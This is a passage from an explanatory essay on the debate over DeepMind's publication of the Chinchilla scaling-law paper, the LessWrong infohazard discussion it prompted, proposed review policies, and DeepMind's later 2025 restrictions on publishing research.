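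A member of DeepMind's safety staff said in an online discussion of one of the company's papers that it generally kept models and code private because releasing them was "a huge hassle", so its secrecy did not necessarily reflect concern about misuse. DeepMind's code was very different from what people outside industry used. The same person thought writing safety sections for every paper that might be progress toward AGI would be a bad use of the safety team's time, and preferred to work on a general policy for such decisions.

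Wasil and colleagues propose three parts of such a policy. A Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from a lab's safety and security teams, would examine important findings. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing. The lab would also store findings in a private repository that records the date of each. This would presumably let researchers prove later that they had been first, and the wish to be first is one of the main reasons scientists rush to publish.

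A board probably couldn't have released only the harmless part of the Chinchilla paper, though. The main result, that developers should train a smaller model on more text, fits in one sentence. Even a table of Chinchilla's test scores would have revealed it if the table included the number of parameters and the training compute. The right ratio of model size to text is useful to forecasters, but it is also the most valuable thing in the paper for anyone training a model.

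DeepMind could still have delayed the paper. Wasil and colleagues point out that a lab can publish a finding later but can't take it back, which is a reason to wait when the consequences are unclear. A delay of six months or a year would have set forecasters back somewhat, but they were predicting events decades away, whereas competing labs could use the result in their next training run. If DeepMind expected others to find the mistake within a year or two anyway, a short delay would have kept most of the benefit of publishing while shortening the head start the paper gave competitors. Labs would also have wasted more money in the meantime.

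### Should people have discussed it in public?

In August 2022, readers of LessWrong had a similar debate about nostalgebraist's essay, which used DeepMind's formula to argue that data now limited language models more than size did. Although the paper had been public for four months by then, some readers thought the essay might be an infohazard, meaning true information whose spread may cause harm.

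Raemon, who helps run the site, guessed that the essay had shortened timelines to advanced AI by one to four weeks. nostalgebraist replied that the labs had read DeepMind's paper months before.

Raemon's guess that the essay sped up the entire field by one to four weeks looks too high. For a lab in Google Brain's position, the whole Chinchilla correction was worth four or five months of growth in compute, and that benefit lasted only until the lab would have found the mistake itself. For Raemon's guess to be right, the essay would have had to be worth about 5% to 20% as much as the discovery, even though it contained no new experiments. The people best able to act on the essay were also the least likely to need it. Writers on LessWrong were discussing the Chinchilla paper within a week of its release, and Nardo counted more than 44 citations of it by mid-September.

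The essay could still have had an effect because many researchers read a paper without working out what it means for their own plans, and nostalgebraist stated the implication much more forcefully than DeepMind had. A manager who read that data was the main constraint might have moved people from designing larger models to collecting text. That might have shortened AI timelines slightly, although the essay used constants that exaggerated the value of more text, so some of that effort might have been excessive.

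Tom Lieberum asked more narrowly that people not suggest ways around the shortage of text data. His request is easier to defend than an objection to the essay itself, because explaining a published result adds little to what competitors know, while a new solution to a problem that holds everyone back might add a great deal. People who hoped the shortage would give safety researchers more time also had a particular reason not to help end it.

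The following month, ESRogs suggested under Nardo's report that labs train on filtered, model-generated data, which was the kind of suggestion Lieberum had asked people not to make. The labs hardly needed it, since ESRogs was comparing the idea to DeepMind's own AlphaZero. ESRogs also guessed that most of the difficulty would be in setting up the generation and evaluation, which a forum comment could not do for them. Following Lieberum's request would have been a small loss to LessWrong, but it would not have protected much.

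Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted people to weigh the harms of such discussions against the benefits. nostalgebraist's reply addressed only the harms. If they were close to zero, almost any benefit would justify the essay. It had at least two benefits: it gave people concerned with AI risk a reason to find out how much text there was, and it made an argument public so that others could correct it.

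The balance of harms and benefits changes if Raemon was right. If an essay brings dangerous AI two weeks closer, everyone working to make AI safe loses two weeks. To make up for that, the essay would have to save each of them two weeks of work on average, or help a few of them much more. Very few essays are that useful. People who agreed on how to weigh harms and benefits could therefore still reach opposite conclusions about the essay, depending on how much they thought the labs had learned from it.

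### How DeepMind's policy changed

Within a year of the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested in an interview with *Time* that the AI industry's culture of openness might need to end, as Wasil and colleagues recount. In the same interview, he compared some people working on AI to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress.

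In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources, seven current and former DeepMind scientists, described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that the company now held back "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

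A paper like Chinchilla would almost certainly count as strategic under that rule. If DeepMind had applied a six-month embargo in March 2022, the paper would have appeared in September, later than nostalgebraist's essay and the argument in its comments actually did. LLaMA, released the following February, might have arrived later or been trained with a different ratio of parameters to data. The delay would not have affected PaLM, which Google Brain had already finished when the paper came out in March. Most of the effect would have been on labs planning large training runs for late 2022.

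The *Financial Times*' sources described a publication policy aimed more at commercial goals than at safety. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the purpose was to keep a competitive advantage as DeepMind focused more on turning its research into products. Investors had worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI.

A company's motive for withholding research affects which papers it withholds. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers complained that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. A company trying to reduce catastrophic risk would usually want weaknesses published, at least once developers had had a chance to fix them, because users and safety researchers need to know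 about them. It would be much more cautious about publishing a method for getting better models from the same chips. A company protecting its commercial interests might hold back both. People who regretted Chinchilla's publication have got some of what they wanted from DeepMind, but they may also have lost research they would have wanted to read.

Competitors and customers have their own reasons to object. The Next Web reported that the head of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, warned that the restrictions would stifle innovation. Google itself had published the Transformer, on which nearly every large language model depends.

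By November 2026, DeepMind's staff were in a separate dispute about what they could say as individuals. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration in the London office with legally binding limits on speech. The clauses restrict criticism of the company for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed its contracts for new hires, but researchers want it to change the old contracts too. A lab could keep its training methods secret while letting its staff speak freely about risks. Outsiders depend more on staff being able to speak about those risks when they can no longer learn about a lab's work from its papers.

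There is no good evidence that DeepMind tightened its publication policy because it regretted publishing Chinchilla. The timing would fit, since other companies had used the result to build strong competing models. But it would fit the success of ChatGPT at least as well, and the 2025 reports describe the rivalry with ChatGPT. A current DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," referring to older work that helped competitors much more than Chinchilla did.
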